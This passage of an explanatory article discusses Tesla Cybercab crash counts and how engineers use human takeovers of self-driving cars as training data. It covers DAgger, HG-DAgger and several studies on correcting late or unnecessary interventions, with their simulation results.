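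The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so no one on board can take over in the usual way. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the two months after the Cybercab service launched. Because of chance alone, the 95% range for the expected number of crashes is about 3 to 16. Without the distance driven, we can't tell whether the Cybercab crashes more often than other cars. We also can't tell from the count who was at fault, and most of Waymo's actual contacts in the Phoenix study happened when someone else drove into the back of its car.

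Waymo now compares its driverless cars with human drivers more carefully. According to Carrier Management, it uses human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood, and counts the same outcome for both groups, such as crashes in which an airbag deploys.

Even a comparison this careful would apply only to the places where the cars drive. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that staff had spent months filming and labelling the streets of the Austin service area, and had trained the software extensively on particular manoeuvres there. A good safety record in Austin would therefore be weak evidence of how safely a customer's Tesla drives in another city.

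## Using takeovers to retrain the system

A single takeover can be useful to engineers, even though takeover counts are a poor measure of reliability. The log records a situation that the system may have handled badly and how a person dealt with it. Engineers can add it to the training data so that the next version may not need the same correction. How much this helps depends on how good the correction was.

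### Why copying good driving isn't enough

Recordings of careful driving rarely include a car returning from the edge of the lane. As the shadow mode example showed, a network trained to copy that driving may steer even worse once a small error has taken the car there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the human driver also reached. If mistakes had no later effect, it would make *Tε* of them on average in *T* steps. In the worst case, however, every step after the first mistake is wrong too. The expected number of mistakes is then about

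*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ *T*²*ε*/2

At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving has 600 steps. With *ε* at 1 in 10,000, the first formula gives 0.06 mistakes and the second gives 18. A real car will often do better than the worst case, because it may drift back to a familiar position by chance.

Recording more good driving doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in a racing game and trained a simple controller to copy the steering. Adding more of the expert's laps didn't make the controller fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. In another game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the controller often got stuck when it was right next to one.

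### DAgger and HG-DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples in the situations that the network itself gets into:

1. Record an expert driving, and train a network to copy the recordings.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and retrain the network.
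5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the version that performs best in validation.

Each round used one lap of about 1,000 examples, and the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In theory, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*² if an expert could recover quickly from any single mistake.

Step 3 is awkward for a human expert in a real car because the expert has to give steering commands that the car may not follow, and people steer badly when they can't feel the effect of their steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide who drives. HG stands for "human-gated". The network drives until the supervisor judges that the car is in danger and takes over. The supervisor then has full control until the car is safe again, and only the supervisor's actions during this recovery go into the training data.

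Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The network trained by plain imitation collided once and left the road six times, the one trained with DAgger did each once, and the one trained with HG-DAgger did neither. The first two networks drove only about a kilometre each, so a difference of one collision means little, and the researchers treat the result as a reason for further tests.

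One study also used takeovers to find out when the network was unreliable. The researchers trained several networks together, measured how much the networks disagreed whenever the human took over, and used the measurements from later takeovers to set a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold collided about 12 times as often as those that started below it.

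Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human can't quickly recognise and react to danger. The crashes in the Gothenburg track experiment suggest that ordinary driver assistance may be such a case.

### Why copying a takeover is risky

A fleet log usually contains more than the recovery. Ren and colleagues used logs that run from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. The simplest way to use such a log is to train the planner to reproduce the recorded path, but this can go wrong in three ways.

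The driver may have acted too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a worker in the road, and the driver brakes after 2 seconds. A 6-second recording of the car's path then contains 2 seconds of the system's mistake and 4 seconds of the driver's correction. A planner that copies this path learns to continue for 28 metres and then brake hard.

The takeover may also have been unnecessary, in which case the planner may learn to brake earlier and harder than it needs to.

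Even a skilful correction may start from a position that a better plan would have avoided. A driver who steers back from the oncoming lane gives the network a useful example of how to return, but not of how to stay out of that lane.

Some evidence from robotics suggests that poor corrections are common. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to step in when a robot's progress stalled. The researchers estimated the value of each action, and the human's was higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The share could be quite different in driving, where people have more practice but less time.

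The timing of a takeover also depends on the supervisor. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who takes over once recent errors add up to more than a threshold. A tolerant supervisor has a high threshold and takes over late, unless a single error is bad enough to exceed it immediately. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes earlier research that likewise treats the moment of intervention as a sign of how much error a person will accept. Takeovers by two drivers of identical cars can therefore train the network differently for the same situation.

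To help people take over earlier, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, showed supervisors of a simulated car its predicted positions over the next second. When a supervisor took over, the software also used the correction as a training example for each of the next four predicted positions, which were a tenth of a second apart. After 10,000 steps of training, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best alternative. Applying the correction to more distant positions made the results worse, because a person would no longer have steered the same way there. The method assumes that the human's correction is the best possible one.

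### How Ren and colleagues correct the corrections

Ren and colleagues change what the planner learns from the takeovers without changing the takeovers themselves. After removing recordings with missing sensor data or broken paths, they had 11,162 takeover segments with about 4 million usable frames.

First, they construct alternatives to the recorded path. They move the human correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If *p*(*s*) is the car's recorded position *s* seconds from now, a path shifted by *Δ* seconds has the position

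*p*(*s* + *Δ*) − *p*(*Δ*)

Subtracting *p*(*Δ*) makes the shifted path start where the car is now. If the driver starts to swerve 2 seconds from now in the log, a 1.5-second shift makes the swerve start in half a second. The later part of the log fills the gap at the end of the path.

A shifted path may not fit the road. On a sharply curved ramp, for example, some shifted paths left the drivable area because the steering moved earlier but the bend stayed where it was. The software also discards a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its direction by more than 30 degrees, and replaces it with a random variation of the recorded path. To provide other options, the researchers add the deployed model's 32 planned paths and three randomly stretched or compressed versions of each. With the recorded path and the five shifted paths or their replacements,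 this makes 134 candidates.

Next, they train a second network, the scorer, to rank the candidates. In normal driving and after a takeover, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to what the car actually did. In the 6 seconds before a takeover, this lesson has only a tenth of the weight, and the scorer also learns to rate the recorded path below the alternatives. If *r* is the recorded path's score and *a* is a type of average of the other scores, the penalty during training is

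log(1 + e^(*r* − *a*))

The penalty is about 2.1 when the recorded path scores 2 points above the average, and 0.13 when it scores 2 points below. The researchers don't label any particular alternative path as correct, because the car never drove those paths and nobody knows what would have happened on them.

On recordings of expert driving without takeovers, the path the scorer chose was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path over 6 seconds. A randomly chosen path was 5.00 metres away, and the best available candidate was 0.33 metres away. The scorer is therefore much better than chance but often misses the best candidate.

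Finally, the scorer selects new training targets. It replaces the recorded path only in the 6 seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 points higher than that path. About 34% of the targets in that window changed. The researchers then retrained the model on the revised targets. The car doesn't need the scorer on the road, so the update doesn't slow down its driving.

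This selection partly protects against unnecessary takeovers, because the candidates include the system's original plans. But the scorer receives no label for whether a takeover was necessary, so it learns to mark down the recorded path before every takeover, including one where the driver only wanted a different route.

### Results in reconstructed scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained model in simulation, using scenes that software had reconstructed from other takeover logs. As the simulated car moved, the software generated camera images and LiDAR data for the car's new position. The table shows how many of the 587 valid scenarios each version of the model completed successfully.

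| Scenario | Total | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

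Directly copying the takeovers helped overall, so even imperfect corrections contain useful information. The full method reduced failures by 37%, from 171 to 108. In one scenario, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit a pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and stopped in time.

Success depends heavily on the details of the method. In separate comparisons on almost the same scenarios, success fell from about 81% to 75% when the researchers shifted the corrections by half a second, and to 73% when they left out the random variations of the model's plans. Replacing targets throughout the system's driving, whenever any candidate scored higher, changed 78% of the targets but reduced success to 79%. With fewer than 600 scenarios, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the smaller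 differences may be due to chance.

The test also has limits that more scenarios wouldn't remove. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated car did, whereas real drivers would have reacted to it. The researchers describe checks for invalid output and for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, but not for unnecessary braking, so a car that braked too often could still do well. Every scenario came from a takeover log, so the test can't show whether the update made ordinary driving worse.

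### Takeovers by a simulated expert

Another way to avoid poor human corrections is to use a computer as the supervisor. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a rule-based program in a driving simulator, which gave the program the exact positions of the road and all traffic. The program took over for 2 seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed too much from the network's.

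In each round, the network first learned to copy the expert's actions from a mixture of takeovers and ordinary driving, then learned to rank the expert's action above its own top choice. The second stage matters because imitation makes good actions more likely but doesn't specifically discourage the bad one that led to the takeover. After several rounds, the share of test routes the network completed on time and without violations had risen from 25.35% to 40.83%. The gains levelled off after the fourth round, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the network's design. Among other limitations, it didn't recognise the colour of traffic lights, so more takeovers couldn't teach it to respond to them.

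In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar simulated expert but also train on the last second before each takeover. No expert action exists for that second, so they give the model a sentence instead, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The model computes its path partly from its own text, so better text should lead to earlier braking. This might not work in other models, since several that Manalu and colleagues tested changed their paths very little when the text changed.

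Adding the earlier second raised the average time-to-collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, but the share of routes completed successfully hardly changed. After three rounds of the full method, that share rose from 64.84% to 73.73%. The car's speed relative to other traffic stayed about the same, so it didn't gain its safety margin simply by driving slowly.

Gao and colleagues also found that driving was best when takeovers made up 20% of the training examples and got steadily worse above that share. Takeovers mostly show the car in trouble, so a network trained on little else can lose the ability to drive normally.

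A simulated expert has no lapses of attention and applies the same rule every time. These experiments therefore show that a network can learn from consistent takeovers, but not that it can learn as well from takeovers by ordinary drivers.

### Inferring the reason for a takeover

Before retraining the system, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to work out why the driver took over. They look for another road user who did something unfamiliar to the system. For each road user, a prediction model that learned from the system's earlier training generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the actual position is extremely unlikely given these predictions, the software treats that moment as the start of the problem. If everyone behaved as expected, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

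The system then practises in a simulation where the road user sometimes repeats the unusual behaviour and sometimes acts differently. The researchers tested this on cases they had reconstructed from robotaxi takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou, using fewer than 5% of the cases for training. The table shows the results for a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road. "Stuck" means the car neither collided nor got through.

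| Training | Collided | Stuck | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the log | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Practising from a randomly chosen moment | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Practising from the inferred moment | 0% | 18% | 82% |

Practice that started at the moment of the takeover barely improved the system, because the mistake had usually happened earlier. This supports Ren and colleagues' decision to change the training targets for the moments before a takeover rather than only copy the human's driving after it.

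The researchers treated 2,400 frames from normal driving as casual takeovers, and the software correctly classed 92.5% of them as casual. But real drivers may be more likely to step in when traffic looks slightly odd. The method can also discard important cases. If the system plans a path too close to a cyclist who is riding normally, nobody has behaved unexpectedly, so the software may class a necessary takeover as casual. It is designed to discard takeovers prompted by objects that the perception system missed. That makes sense if engineers repair perception separately, but in an end-to-end model, retraining should fix those errors.

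### How supervision affects what the system learns

When a supervisor misses an error, the system has no takeover to learn from. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors of a kind that supervisors catch 99% of the time and 1,000 of a kind they catch half the time. The logs will contain 990 corrections of the first kind and 500 of the second. Retraining will then focus on the errors that supervisors already handle well, although the others are more likely to cause a crash.

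Missed errors can also enter the training data as good driving. Ren and colleagues' method uses the recorded path as the training target except in the 6 seconds before a takeover. If the car runs a stop sign unnoticed 20 seconds before the driver takes over for another reason, the planner learns to do the same. These effects follow from how the methods work, but none of the studies measured them. Measuring them would require an independent way to find the errors that supervisors missed.

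Cautious supervisors could make a system timid. Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Their car got stuck in 39% of cases when they treated the wrong moment as the reason for a takeover, but they chose that moment at random, and no cautious driver was involved. In Ren and colleagues' test, direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in, but the difference was five scenarios out of 245. Researchers could measure the effect properly by training one copy of a system on takeovers by cautious drivers and another on takeovers by tolerant drivers, then comparing how the copies drive.

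Researchers have measured the fall in corrections as a system improves, but only in small experiments and simulations. In Kelly and colleagues' last training round, the supervisor provided fewer examples than planned because the network needed less help. Cai and colleagues found that takeovers became less frequent during training. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the number of samples fell from 8,596 in the first round to 6,106 in the second, then stayed around 6,000.

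The fall could be much steeper on the road. In the earlier invented example of the combined reliability of system and supervisor, the supervisor would make 990 useful corrections per million kilometres with the early system and about 7 with the mature one.

If drivers also make 1,000 unnecessary takeovers over the same distance, the useful share of the logs falls from about half to less than 1%. A larger fleet would collect more useful corrections, but unnecessary takeovers would increase in proportion. Engineers would therefore depend increasingly on software that can tell the two apart.
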